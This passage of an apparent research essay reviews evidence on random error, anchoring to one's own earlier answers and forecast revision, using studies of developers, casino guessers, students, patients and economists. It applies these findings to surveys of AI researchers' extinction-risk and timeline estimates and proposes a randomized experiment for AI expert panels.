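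Grimstad and Jørgensen calculated how much this inconsistency alone would limit accuracy. Even if the work took exactly the average of a developer's two estimates, so that the developer had no bias, a single estimate would be wrong by about 20%. They also totaled each developer's six first estimates and six second estimates to see whether the errors would cancel. The median difference between the two totals was 36%, compared with 50% for single tasks, so much of the inconsistency remained.

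The developers had also worked on the same system in an earlier experiment, where they estimated tasks and then completed them. Grimstad and Jørgensen chose three who had been accurate, three who had been inaccurate and one in between. The more consistent developers were slightly less accurate, mainly because of Developer 1, whose repeated estimates had the smallest median difference of the group, 11%, but whose median error in the earlier experiment was 81%. Without Developer 1, the more consistent developers were more accurate. With only six or seven people, neither result means much, but Developer 1 is a real example of someone who, like the biased forecaster in the coin game, is consistent but wrong.

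The study was also small, so the exact amount of noise is uncertain. The developers probably looked more consistent than they would be at work, because the specifications were clearer than usual and nobody was in a hurry. The inconsistency was no smaller for longer tasks. When both of a developer's estimates exceeded eight hours, they differed by 93% on average, compared with 68% for the other pairs.

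### Averaging a person's two answers

If part of a person's error is random, the average of their two answers should be more accurate than either answer alone. Psychologists call this the wisdom of the inner crowd. The name comes from the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses is usually better than a typical guess. The size of the improvement shows how much of the error was random.

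The squared error of the average of two answers is always lower than the mean of their two squared errors, by a quarter of the squared difference between the answers. For the expert who says 5% and then 12%, averaging improves the Brier score by 0.07²/4, or about 0.0012, whether or not the event happens. If the random errors in the two answers are independent, averaging halves the random error but leaves the systematic error unchanged. Doubling the improvement therefore gives the random error in a typical answer.

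Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight general knowledge questions. Participants answered the questions, then unexpectedly had to give a second, different answer to each, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two answers was more accurate than a single answer in both groups, and the improvement was larger after three weeks. Because the instructions required a different answer, we can't tell from the experiment how often people would have repeated their first one. FORRT's *Measuring the Crowd Within*, an entry in a collection of replication results, lists one replication, by Steegen and colleagues in 2014. That replication found the benefit both immediately and after three weeks, but did not confirm that waiting makes it larger.

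In one experiment, simply repeating the question barely improved accuracy. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. The students' first answers were off by about 130 years. Half of the students simply dated the events again, and averaging their two answers reduced the error by only 0.3 percentage points. The other half had to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to give a new date. Averaging their two answers reduced the error by 4.1 points. Averaging one student's first answer with another student's reduced it by 7.1 points.

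Herzog and Hertwig conclude that people can imitate a second person by drawing on knowledge they didn't use the first time. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, accept that averaging one's own answers helps but dispute that the special instructions are necessary. The 0.3-point gain is the more interesting figure for measuring noise. It may be that the students' errors were almost entirely systematic, or that the students remembered their first answers, or how they reached them, and so repeated the same random errors.

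The gains in this experiment came from pairs of answers on opposite sides of the truth. If an event happened in 1800, guesses of 1810 and 1820 are wrong by 15 years on average, and so is their midpoint. Guesses of 1810 and 1780 are also wrong by 15 years on average, but their midpoint, 1795, is wrong by only 5. When students simply answered again, their two answers fell on opposite sides of the true date 7.9% of the time, compared with 17.6% for answers from two different students.

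Two estimates of a single event's probability can't fall on either side of the outcome, because the outcome is always 0% or 100%. Suppose an expert says 5% and then 12%, and the event doesn't happen. The average of the two answers, 8.5%, is off by 8.5 percentage points, which is also the average error of the two answers. But its Brier score is better than their average Brier score, because squaring penalizes the larger error more heavily. Whether averaging one's own probabilities helps therefore depends on how one measures accuracy. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* lists a 2000 study of averaged probability estimates by Ariely and colleagues among those that found a smaller benefit from averaging within one person than from averaging across people.

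### Evidence from 1.2 million casino guesses

The time between estimates matters for telling noise from memory, but few experiments vary it much. The Dutch chain Holland Casino provided a natural test. For seven weeks at the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess the number of objects in a large transparent container, and the closest guesses won or shared €100,000. Many visitors guessed more than once. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analyzes the logarithms of the nearly 1.2 million guesses, because people's errors with large numbers tend to be multiplicative.

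People's first two guesses had a correlation of more than 0.8 when submitted at the same moment, but about 0.5 when submitted several weeks apart. The part of the agreement that depended on the delay halved about every eight days, leaving roughly a sixth after three weeks. The same people would have looked much more reliable if retested within a single session than a month later. This could help explain why Ashton found different averages for the two kinds of repeat, and it suggests that Herzog and Hertwig's students had more random error than their second answers showed.

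Averaging two guesses helped more when they were further apart in time, reducing the squared error by 16–18% for simultaneous guesses and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. Across the 2013 competition, the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. Averaging therefore reduced the squared error by about 16% compared with a typical single guess, and doubling that figure puts the random share of the error at about 31%. This is probably an underestimate, because many people guessed twice in quick succession and repeated the same random errors.

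Some of the variation between guesses had causes other than occasion noise. Visitors could talk to each other and improve their methods, and they chose when to guess again. They also had a reason to vary their guesses on purpose, because entering the same number twice would hardly have improved their chance of winning. Survey respondents who give a probability have no such reason. The correlation of 0.5 may therefore make the visitors look less consistent than they would have been if asked for their single best guess each time.

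### Why a second person helps more

Van Dolder and van den Assem divide the error in each guess into three parts. The first is shared by everyone, for example when the container makes its contents look fewer than they are. The second is personal bias, such as one visitor's habit of guessing high. The third is random error, which changes from one guess to the next. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the random error. Averaging across people also reduces personal bias, because people's biases differ. Neither method reduces the shared error.

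If personal bias has variance τ² and random error has variance σ², averaging unlimited guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1 + σ²/τ² people. After removing the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that personal bias had about twice the variance of random error, which makes one person's unlimited guesses equivalent to single guesses from about 1.5 people. With very long intervals between the guesses, the figure was between 1.75 and 1.99. The table shows the squared error that remains with these proportions, excluding the error that everybody shares.

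| Answers averaged | If a third of the variance is random | If half of the variance is random |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% |
| Two from the same person | 83% | 75% |
| Unlimited number from the same person | 67% | 50% |
| Two from different people | 50% | 50% |
| Ten from different people | 10% | 10% |

Two people's combined guesses are more accurate than any number of guesses one person makes close together in time. If that person spreads the guesses far apart, they can at best match the accuracy of two people. Personal bias is probably even larger in most professional work, because two economists or two physicians have had different training and seen different cases, whereas the casino visitors all looked at the same container.

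A smaller, informal study gave a similar result. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey in which readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten guessed a distance twice. Excluding impossible answers, first guesses were off by 858 km, second guesses by 898 km, and the average of the two by 845 km. Averaging a reader's two guesses reduced the error by only 1.5% compared with the first guess, while averaging with another reader's guess reduced it much more. Second guesses were worse than first guesses here but better in the casino, so people have no general reason to trust their latest answer over their earlier one.

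### How far this applies to estimates about AI

Most of these studies used questions with clear cues. The physicians and the developers had a written description of each case, and the visitors could look at the container. An AI researcher asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 sees only a sentence or two and has to recall the evidence. The researcher may think of a recent safety incident one day and of how slowly companies adopt new technology another day. Even people with a complete file in front of them vary in this way. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a study by Simonsohn in which the weather changed how much weight reviewers of college applications gave to academic qualities.

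Experts also tend to be less consistent when outcomes are hard to predict. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a comparison by Shanteau, Weiss and colleagues in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers. Predicting AI in 2100 is more like a stockbroker's problem than a weather forecaster's, so estimates about AI probably contain at least as much random error, relative to their size, as estimates in most of the professions in these studies. This is only an inference, because none of the studies asked about distant events.

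In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) argue that experts give good probabilities when they know the subject, can express their uncertainty in a familiar form, and can learn from results. American weather forecasters meet all these conditions. They have large amounts of data, practice giving probabilities, and soon find out whether it rained. For some types of weather, their forecasts beat the statistical methods available in the 1980s. Experience isn't enough without attention to results. Blackjack dealers who saw thousands of hands a week judged the frequency of different hands no better than other people.

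Forecasters of distant events can't learn from results. Wright and colleagues recommend checking whether such forecasts are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. For example, an expert should not think extinction caused by AI is more likely than extinction from any cause. This can be done before the outcomes are known, but people who pass the check may still forecast badly. In two of their own studies, Wright and colleagues found no relation between how coherent people's probabilities were and how well calibrated they were.

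The results on averaging apply more directly to AI surveys, which usually report a figure for a whole group. Suppose each expert's answer contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. One expert's answer could easily move from 5% to 12% through random error alone. But the standard deviation of the error falls to 1 point in the average of 100 experts, and to about 0.3 points in the average of 1,000. Occasion noise can therefore explain large changes in one expert's answers, but not a large change in the average of a big survey. That needs another explanation, such as news, the question's wording or who responded.

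A stable average can still be wrong, because averaging does not remove the error that everybody shares. Each of the three casino competitions received more than 350,000 guesses, enough to remove almost all the random error. The geometric mean, which suits multiplicative errors, was still 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. The ordinary mean was between four and eleven times the true number, because people can overestimate by far more than they can underestimate.

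Estimates of low probabilities can err further upward than downward, because no answer can go below zero. These errors do not cancel out in the mean, so noise can inflate the mean estimate of a rare catastrophe in a survey and in every later one. The median is less sensitive to such errors.

Nobody has a way to disguise a repeat of the best-known questions about AI, as studies have done with patient files. A developer may not notice that one of sixty database tasks is a repeat, but an AI researcher who has publicly put the risk of extinction at 10% will recognize the question immediately.

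## Experiments on anchoring to one's own earlier answer

An AI researcher who recognizes a question from last year's survey can think it through again or start from their old answer. Most anchoring experiments can't measure how much people rely on their own earlier answers, because the anchors weren't the participants' own forecasts.

### Anchors that were never forecasts

In a classic 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman generated a random number between 0 and 100, asked people whether the United Nations had more African members than that, and then asked them to estimate how many it had. The random number significantly affected the estimates, as Falk and Zimmermann (2011) recount in *Preferences for Consistency*. Any effect was an error, because the number carried no information about the United Nations. But an expert's forecast from last year sums up what the expert knew at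 the time, so ignoring it would often be a mistake.

Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied anchors that people come up with themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka might start from 0 °C, where water freezes, and go down until the number seems plausible. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they asked people how they reached their answers, and people mentioned adjusting only from anchors they had come up with themselves. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), Epley and Gilovich found that people tend to adjust too little. One explanation is that people stop at the first plausible value they reach, which lies between the anchor and the truth.

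These anchors are more like an expert's old forecast, but Epley and Gilovich describe them as values that people know are wrong, though close to the right answer. For example, people who start from 0 °C when estimating the freezing point of vodka know that 0 °C is wrong. An expert who said 5% last year, however, gave it as a best estimate, may still believe it, and doesn't know whether it was too high or too low. Researchers also disagree about how the adjustment works. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two replications of a 2006 paper by Epley and Gilovich, one failed and one mixed. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in one direction.

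### Writing down an estimate before the evidence arrives

Falk and Zimmermann ran an experiment that came closer to the situation of a survey respondent. They showed 54 people, mostly students, a bowl of 3,000 peas and offered them up to €10 for an accurate estimate of the number. The experimenter had 28 of them write down an estimate, then went to each one and recorded it. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then unexpectedly received a sheet with the average estimate of an earlier group, 2,615, and a note that such averages are often close to the truth. Those who had already given an estimate could revise it, and the others gave their only one.

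Of the people who had written nothing beforehand, 54% gave a final answer within 300 peas of 2,615, compared with 28% of those who had written a first estimate. The second group's final answers were also, on average, 512 peas further from the true number, an additional error of 17%. The groups were small and final answers ranged from 500 to 5,800, so the effect could be much smaller or larger.

Participants should have given their first estimates little weight. If a participant was about as good at guessing as the 61 members of the earlier group, with independent errors, the participant's own guess should have counted for 1 part in 62. Some may have had reason to think they were better than average, but only 5 of the 28 had started closer to the truth than 2,615. Many still barely changed their estimates, and the correlation between first and final estimates was 0.53. A forecast from someone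 who has studied AI for years deserves more weight than a guess made after glancing at a bowl, so an expert who keeps an old answer isn't so clearly making a mistake.

The new information was also reliable. If the number on the sheet had been far too high, the people who stuck to their own estimates might well have done better than the others. So the experiment shows that writing down an estimate makes people resist new information, but whether this hurts accuracy in general depends on how reliable the information is. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) again reports that writing down an initial estimate before learning more "significantly and substantially" reduced the accuracy of people's final beliefs.

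Having an opinion may be enough to anchor people to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked students how many calories various foods contain. The table shows three of their groups.

| What students saw | Own estimate first? | Average error of final answer (calories) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the food and five other people's estimates | Yes | 76.2 |
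| Name of the food and six other people's estimates | No | 76.0 |
| Six other people's estimates, but not the name of the food | No | 66.0 |

Students who didn't know what the food was gave the best answers, because they had no opinion of their own and weighed the estimates more evenly. Students who knew the food did equally badly whether or not they had first stated a number. Those two groups come from separate studies, and the second saw one more outside estimate, so this comparison is weaker than the one in the pea experiment. Both results can still be right, because people looking at a bowl of peas may have no number in mind until asked for one, whereas most people already have some idea of how many calories are in an orange.

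AI experts resemble the students who knew the food. Many have thought about the arrival of human-level AI, or argued about it with colleagues, before taking any survey, so leaving the question out of one survey would not make it new to them in the next.

### Why people keep their first answer

Falk and Zimmermann proposed in 2011 that people want to look consistent because others take consistency as a sign of ability. They tested this by asking students to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, each shown for a minute. Both texts contained 233, and the students knew only that the two counts were equal. In one version, 64 students also knew that another participant would later choose one of two students for a further task, worth at least €10 to whoever was chosen. That participant saw only the gap between each student's two estimates. The other 72 students only made the two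 estimates for money.

Without an audience, students' two estimates differed by 54 on average and had a correlation of 0.37. With an audience, the difference fell to 17 and the correlation rose to 0.94. The students were right that the audience wanted consistency, since 75% of the participants who chose between students picked the more consistent one. More consistent students were also more accurate when they had no audience, but consistency was not significantly related to accuracy when they had one. Test-retest reliability can therefore be high just because people know that someone is checking their consistency.

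Falk and Zimmermann's later paper attributes the effect of a written estimate mainly to an internal desire to act consistently. If so, withholding individual answers from publication, as most expert surveys do, would remove only part of the pressure to repeat an earlier answer. Experts who have published a probability of catastrophe face more pressure. But Falk and Zimmermann expect it to ease when everyone can see that circumstances have changed, and an AI researcher can usually point to new models as a reason for a new number.

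A statement can influence later behavior even if it took little effort to make. In another of their experiments, 32 people answered a survey that asked how much of a hypothetical €15 they would give to charity, and their average answer was €4.27. When they then received a real €15, they gave €5.38 on average, and almost two thirds gave exactly the amount they had stated. Another 32 people, who were not asked the hypothetical question, gave an average of €7.63. Survey forecasts also take little effort, and a respondent who gives one in a few seconds may still feel bound by it later.

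A simpler explanation is limited attention. Thinking takes effort, and someone who has already written a number can finish the task by leaving it alone, whereas someone who has written nothing has to think about the new information before answering. Falk and Zimmermann argue that the effort of thinking can't explain the pea experiment because both groups had formed a belief about the number before they saw the sheet. That is an assumption, and the people who wrote nothing may have put off most of their thinking until they had to answer. In surveys, asking experts to spend more time on a question should help if the cause is limited attention, but it would do little if the cause is a desire to be consistent.

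### Evidence that first answers do little harm

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) compared people who formed their own view before getting advice with people who got the advice first. In all five studies, those who got the advice first gave fewer estimates close to it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, those who judged first were also more accurate and less influenced by bad advice.

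This is nearly the reverse of the pea experiment, where people without a first estimate stayed closer to the new number. Trust may explain the difference. Rader and colleagues found that the pushing away depended on how confident people were in the advice, and Falk and Zimmermann had told everyone that averages like theirs were often right. News about AI varies in how trustworthy it is, from careful measurements to company announcements, so a first estimate might make an expert too slow to accept the measurements but usefully slow to accept the announcements.

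Olson, Twardy and colleagues (2014), in *Interval Elicitation of Forecasts in a Prediction Market*, tested anchoring in real forecasts. They ran a market in which participants could see and edit the current probability of events of interest to US intelligence agencies. They required a random half of the 2,551 people who registered to give a lowest, highest and best estimate before seeing the market's current probability. They suspected that the others would anchor on that probability.

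People who had to give a best estimate before seeing the market's number made edits afterward that differed significantly from their estimates, so the number did influence them. But their first edits did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen the number from the start, and neither group's edits were significantly more accurate than the other's. Olson and colleagues concluded that the market's influence "should not be seen as a bias", because it did not make forecasts worse and may have made them better.

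The anchor in that experiment was a market probability. Moving toward such a probability is usually sensible because it combines the knowledge of many traders, whereas an expert's old answer contains only what that expert already knew. The experiment still offers some evidence about anchoring to one's own answer, because people who had just committed to an estimate could have stuck to it and apparently did not. However, only 80 of the 412 people who gave estimates went on to edit the market, and those who felt bound by their first answer might have been the ones who stopped.

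Survey experiments provide similar evidence. In these, researchers often ask for a belief, provide information, and ask again. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) and Clifford and colleagues (2021) found signs that the first question does not greatly distort the results. Economists often wait one to eight weeks before asking again because they expect numerical anchoring to fade. In the pea and calorie experiments, the second answer came minutes after the first. After a year, the effect is probably smaller than in those experiments for most people, except those who remember their number or have published it.

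In a preregistered experiment with 732 people, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) found that anchors had less effect when people described a whole distribution of possible values than when they gave only its mean (*Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*). But seeing an anchor first made the distributions narrower. If an expert's own earlier answer acts as an anchor in the same way, being reminded of it could make the expert look more certain without any new evidence.

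### Misremembered forecasts

An expert can anchor only on what they remember of an old answer. In early 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trip to China, such as a meeting with Mao, and 15 of his trip to the Soviet Union. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their probabilities, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. They also asked which events the students thought had happened.

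*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) found that about three quarters of the students tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the students answered two weeks after their predictions and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events the students thought had not happened, with 57% tending to recall lower probabilities than they had given. The next table shows typical recalled probabilities, calculated from the lines Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data.

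| Original forecast | Recalled, if the student thought the event happened | Recalled, if the student thought it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 13% |
| 30% | 65% | 26% |
| 50% | 73% | 39% |
| 70% | 80% | 51% |
| 90% | 87% | 64% |

Some of these values rest on few judgments, because students rarely gave low probabilities to events that then happened. But the direction of the bias is clear. Having stated a forecast did little to reduce it, since students who had never made predictions and had to work out what they would have said showed much the same bias.

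Fischhoff and Beyth explain why misremembering a forecast makes it harder to learn from it. Suppose someone gave an event a 30% chance, it happened, and they now remember having said 50%. They may decide to prepare better for 50% events, which leaves them just as unprepared for the next 30% event. If they had remembered their real forecast, they might have learned that they understood the subject less well than they thought.

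The same error would affect forecasts about AI. Suppose an expert put a 30% chance on a model passing some difficult test by the end of the year, and it did. If the expert now remembers saying 65%, the result seems mostly expected and gives them little reason to change their other forecasts. There is no outcome yet to distort their memory of the probability they gave for extinction by 2100, but experts revise that number partly by asking themselves how surprising recent events were. Without a written record of their earlier forecasts, they will probably find those events less surprising than they were, and revise too little.

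Researchers can't measure revisions by asking experts what they used to think. An expert who has gone from 5% to 12% might recall having said 9%, and the change would appear to be 3 points instead of 7. The people who changed most may misremember their earlier answers most. In *Information Uptake*, Schweickart (2015) had people answer estimation questions, offered them numerical advice, and then asked them to recall their first answers. The recalled answers shifted toward the advice only among people who had used it.

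### Showing experts their previous answers

A written record solves the memory problem, but researchers then have to decide whether experts should see it before they answer again. Survey researchers call such reminders dependent interviewing, and they can reduce spurious change. For example, if a survey asks people to describe their jobs from scratch every year, some will describe the same job differently and appear to have changed occupation. But people who see an old answer may confirm it because that is easier than explaining what has changed.

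Medical researchers have tested both possibilities using questionnaires about breathlessness, fatigue and mood. Guyatt, Berman and colleagues (*Should study subjects see their previous responses?*, 1985) gave the questionnaires to 43 patients in stable condition three times, two weeks apart. Answers varied much less when patients could see their previous ones. In a separate group of 13 patients who received better treatment, the reported improvement was about as large whether or not they saw their old answers, so there was no sign that seeing them hid a real change. But the improvement was large, and 13 people are too few to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity to change.

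Lower variance alone could mean that patients copied their old answers. In a randomized trial, *Should study subjects see their previous responses*, Guyatt, Townsend and colleagues (1989) therefore compared the changes patients reported with changes in lung function and in how far they could walk in six minutes. When patients saw their old answers, changes in their reports of breathlessness and fatigue matched these measurements better. This is strong evidence that the old answers helped, at least over short intervals. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial to Evaluate the Effect of Informing Patients*, Schünemann, Guyatt and colleagues (2002) repeated the comparison in 85 patients with a three-month gap and found little difference.

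These results don't transfer easily to forecasts. A patient who sees last month's answer can compare it with how they feel now, and the old answer mainly reminds them how they used the scale. An expert on AI risk has no such direct access to the right number. Schweickart's experiments on estimates are closer to forecasting. He asked people to estimate the populations of various countries, gave them figures for some, and then asked again. People were more likely to reject the figures if they could see their earlier estimates.

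One solution is to show experts their old answer only after they have given a new one. They can then correct a slip or a misread question, or explain what changed their mind. If researchers record the new answer before and after this step, they can still study the fresh judgment and can also measure how much seeing the old answer changes it. This method takes extra time, and it works only once with experts who then expect to be shown their old answer and keep a note of it.

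### Revisions between Delphi rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers (often with reasons), and then answer again. They can usually see their own previous answer too. Anonymity lets them change their minds without embarrassment, but it can't remove their own wish to be consistent. The XPT used a similar process.

When experts revise their estimates between rounds, both their own earlier answer and the group's answers influence the revision. If the five experts from the earlier example, who gave 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 20%, each move halfway toward the group's mean of 8%, their second-round estimates are 4.5%, 5%, 6.5%, 10% and 14%. The spread has halved, which looks like growing agreement, but the mean is still 8%. If the experts have seen only each other's numbers, the mean improves only if those further from the truth move more than the others.

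Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's first study amounts to a small Delphi round without discussion. Students gave a calorie estimate, saw five others, and answered again. They kept their first answer in 52.5% of cases. Revising reduced their average error from 91 to 76 calories, about as accurate as the average of two estimates, but averaging all six would have reduced it to 55. If experts behave similarly, a second round makes each of them somewhat more accurate, but researchers may gain more by averaging the first answers.

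The students in that study saw no reasons for the estimates, so they had little basis for judging whose was best. Delphi panelists who exchange arguments can learn something that they couldn't learn from an average of the estimates. For the same reason, a Delphi study can't show how stable an expert's opinion is. Someone who moves from 5% to 12% between rounds might have heard a good argument, deferred to the majority, or given a noisy answer the first time.

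### A test for AI panels

It is hard to isolate the effect of anchoring to one's own earlier answer, because experts' first answers also reflect what they know. Experts who said 20% last year will tend to give higher answers this year than those who said 5%, even if none of them remembers what they said. Researchers therefore need to change some first answers at random without changing what the experts know.

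Changing the question order, as in O'Hagan's census experiment, could shift experts' first answers. In the first survey, one random group would get an order that raises answers, another would get an order that lowers them, and a third would not get the question. Months later, all three would get the question in the same form. The table assumes that first answers average 10% with the order that lowers them and 14% with the order that raises them, and that news between the surveys would lead experts answering afresh to say 20%. In the last column, experts give equal weight to their old answer and their fresh judgment.

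| Group | First survey | Second survey without own-anchoring | Second survey with own-anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower order | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Higher order | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| Not asked | None | 20% | 20% |

The gap between the first two groups in the second survey is the cleanest evidence of anchoring. The groups know the same things on average, so if the gap shrank from 4 points to 2, that would mean experts give their old answer half the weight. The third group shows whether answering the first survey slows experts' response to news. Psychologists have long used a related method, the Solomon four-group design, to measure whether taking one test affects the results of a later one.

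Researchers could also show a random half of the first two groups their old answers before the second survey. If the gap were much larger among these experts, that would be a good reason to hide old answers. Some of the questions should resolve within a year so that researchers can check accuracy, because anchoring to one's own earlier answer might make forecasts more accurate when the news is misleading and less accurate when it is important.

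If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the experiment would need about 140 experts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point difference between the first and third groups, and nearly 900 in each to detect the 2-point gap. A large survey like ESPAI might reach that number with one question. A smaller panel such as LEAP could assign experts to groups separately for each of several dozen questions and combine the results.

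No AI survey appears to have run this experiment. Existing data may allow a rough version, since ESPAI used two versions of its timing questions and some people who responded in 2016 answered again in 2019. There are probably too few of these repeat respondents for a firm result.

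## Revision records of economists, climate scientists and tournament forecasters

People who anchor on their earlier answer adjust to news over several revisions, so each revision helps predict the next. Economic forecasters' records are good for finding this pattern because many of them have forecast the same quantities every month or quarter for years, and official statistics eventually show how far off they were.

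### A test that needs no outcomes

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed comparing successive forecasts of the same event, such as economic growth in 2011. If each forecast makes full use of the earlier ones, each revision should be uncorrelated with the one before it. This follows from the martingale property, since a forecaster who expects to lower a forecast again should make the full reduction now.

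In the following example, two forecasters start by predicting growth of 3.0%. Bad news in the first quarter justifies a cut of 1.6 points, and good news in the third justifies a rise of 0.8 points. One forecaster makes each revision in full, while the other always publishes the average of their last forecast and the number that the news justifies.

| Quarter | Full response | Revision | Half response | Revision |
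|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0% | – | 3.0% | – |
| 1 | 1.4% | −1.6 | 2.2% | −0.8 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0 | 1.8% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 2.2% | +0.8 | 2.0% | +0.2 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 0 | 2.1% | +0.1 |

The test multiplies each revision by the one before it and adds up the products. The sum is zero for the full response and 0.32 − 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.26 for the half response. Dividing 0.26 by 0.84, the sum of the squares of the first three revisions, gives a slope of 0.31, so a revision of one point predicts a further 0.31 points in the same direction. Over many such series the slope would approach 0.5, the weight this forecaster gives to the old number. A single series proves little, because a run of bad news could produce the same slope in a perfect forecaster's record.

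The test doesn't use outcomes, so it also works for events that are decades away. Nordhaus applied it to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests. An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), found that major forecasters adjusted slowly, as if they disliked "inconsistency", meaning large and rapid changes in their forecasts.

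### Slow averages and hasty individuals

Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, ran the test on 188,639 forecasts, mostly from banks and research institutes, of economic growth in 36 countries. Each forecaster could predict a given year's growth up to 24 times, once a month from January of the year before. Many forecasts didn't change from one month to the next, so they measured revisions over three months.

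At the shortest horizon, a one-point revision of a country's average forecast predicted a further revision of 0.40 points in the same direction, compared with 0.20 points for individual forecasters. When Dovern and colleagues analyzed 31 countries separately, revisions to the average forecast were more predictable than revisions to individual forecasts in 29 of them. Averaging therefore caused some of the average forecast's slowness to adjust.

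Dovern and colleagues found that 80–90% of forecasters had changed their number at least once in the previous three months, so most were paying attention, even if many of the changes were tiny. This counts against the theory that forecasters ignore the news for long periods and then catch up completely. Under that theory, each forecaster would pass Nordhaus's test, because every revision would take in all the news so far, but the average of many forecasters who catch up at different times would move slowly. The slope for the average was about 0.5 across all horizons, which would imply that people update every six months on average.

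In a related test, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared each revision of the average forecast with the remaining error, the gap between the revised forecast and the outcome. Upward revisions are too small if outcomes are usually higher than the new average, and too large if they are usually lower. Their data on professional forecasters and other groups, from the United States and elsewhere, showed widespread signs of slow adjustment.

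Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, then applied the test to individuals as well. They used 22 series of forecasts made between 1968 and 2016, from two American surveys of about 40 forecasters each. One, the Survey of Professional Forecasters, is anonymous, while the other, Blue Chip, names the participating financial institutions. The table gives the slopes for some of the forecasts from the anonymous survey. A slope of 0.56 means that after a one-point increase in the forecast, the outcome was on average 0.56 points higher than the new forecast.

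| Quantity | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP before adjusting for inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Housing starts | 0.40 | −0.23 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Interest rate on three-month government debt | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Interest rate on top-rated corporate bonds | −0.01 | −0.22 |

The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so at the 5% level in nine. The slope for individual forecasters was negative in 14 series, and significantly so in eight. Unemployment and short-term interest rates were exceptions, because individuals also revised those forecasts too little. Using a model of how people exaggerate the importance of news, Bordalo and colleagues estimated that forecasters typically reacted about 50% more strongly than they should have.

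### How both can be true

The average forecast can move too little even when each forecaster moves too far, because forecasters have different information. Suppose growth will be one percentage point higher than everyone expected, and each of four forecasters gets an imprecise private clue about this, such as a conversation with a manufacturer. If the clue is as uncertain as the forecaster's earlier view, a Bayesian should move halfway toward it. The last column shows what happens if everyone moves 50% further than that.

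| Forecaster | Change the clue suggests | Bayesian revision | Exaggerated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 points | +1.5 | +2.25 |
| B | −1 point | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| C | +2 points | +1.0 | +1.50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+1 point** | **+0.5** | **+0.75** |

The errors in the clues cancel out, so the average clue is exactly right, but each forecaster sees only their own. A Bayesian sensibly discounts that clue by half, so the average forecast rises by only half a point. Even when everyone overreacts to their own clue, the average forecast is still a quarter of a point too low.

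If this happened for many years, the second test would give a slope of 0 for Bayesian individuals and 1 for their average. For the forecasters who overreact, the slope would be −0.33 for individuals and +0.33 for the average. Bordalo and colleagues also found a negative slope for individuals and a positive one for the average for most economic quantities.

As more clues arrive next quarter, the average will probably rise again. It will therefore fail Nordhaus's test even if nobody gives too much weight to their own earlier answer. A slow-moving average, whether of growth forecasts or of AI timelines, doesn't prove that individuals are anchoring on their own earlier answers. Researchers need each person's record to detect that.

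The real forecasters did seem to know or notice different things. In most quarters, fewer than 80% of them revised in the same direction, and this was true for each of the 22 series. Long-term interest rates also fit the explanation. Everyone can watch bond prices, which already combine what many traders know, and the average forecast of these rates showed little or no delay. Kučinskas and Peters (2018), in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, used a different method and reached a similar conclusion about inflation. Forecasters reacted too little to shocks that affected everyone and too much to those specific to themselves.

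### How solid the evidence of overreaction is

Random error can look like overreaction here, as in the tests on language models. If every published forecast contains an independent random error, and the forecaster otherwise responds perfectly to news, a slope of −0.2 would arise when the standard deviation of the errors is about 58% of that of the genuine revisions. If the genuine revisions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

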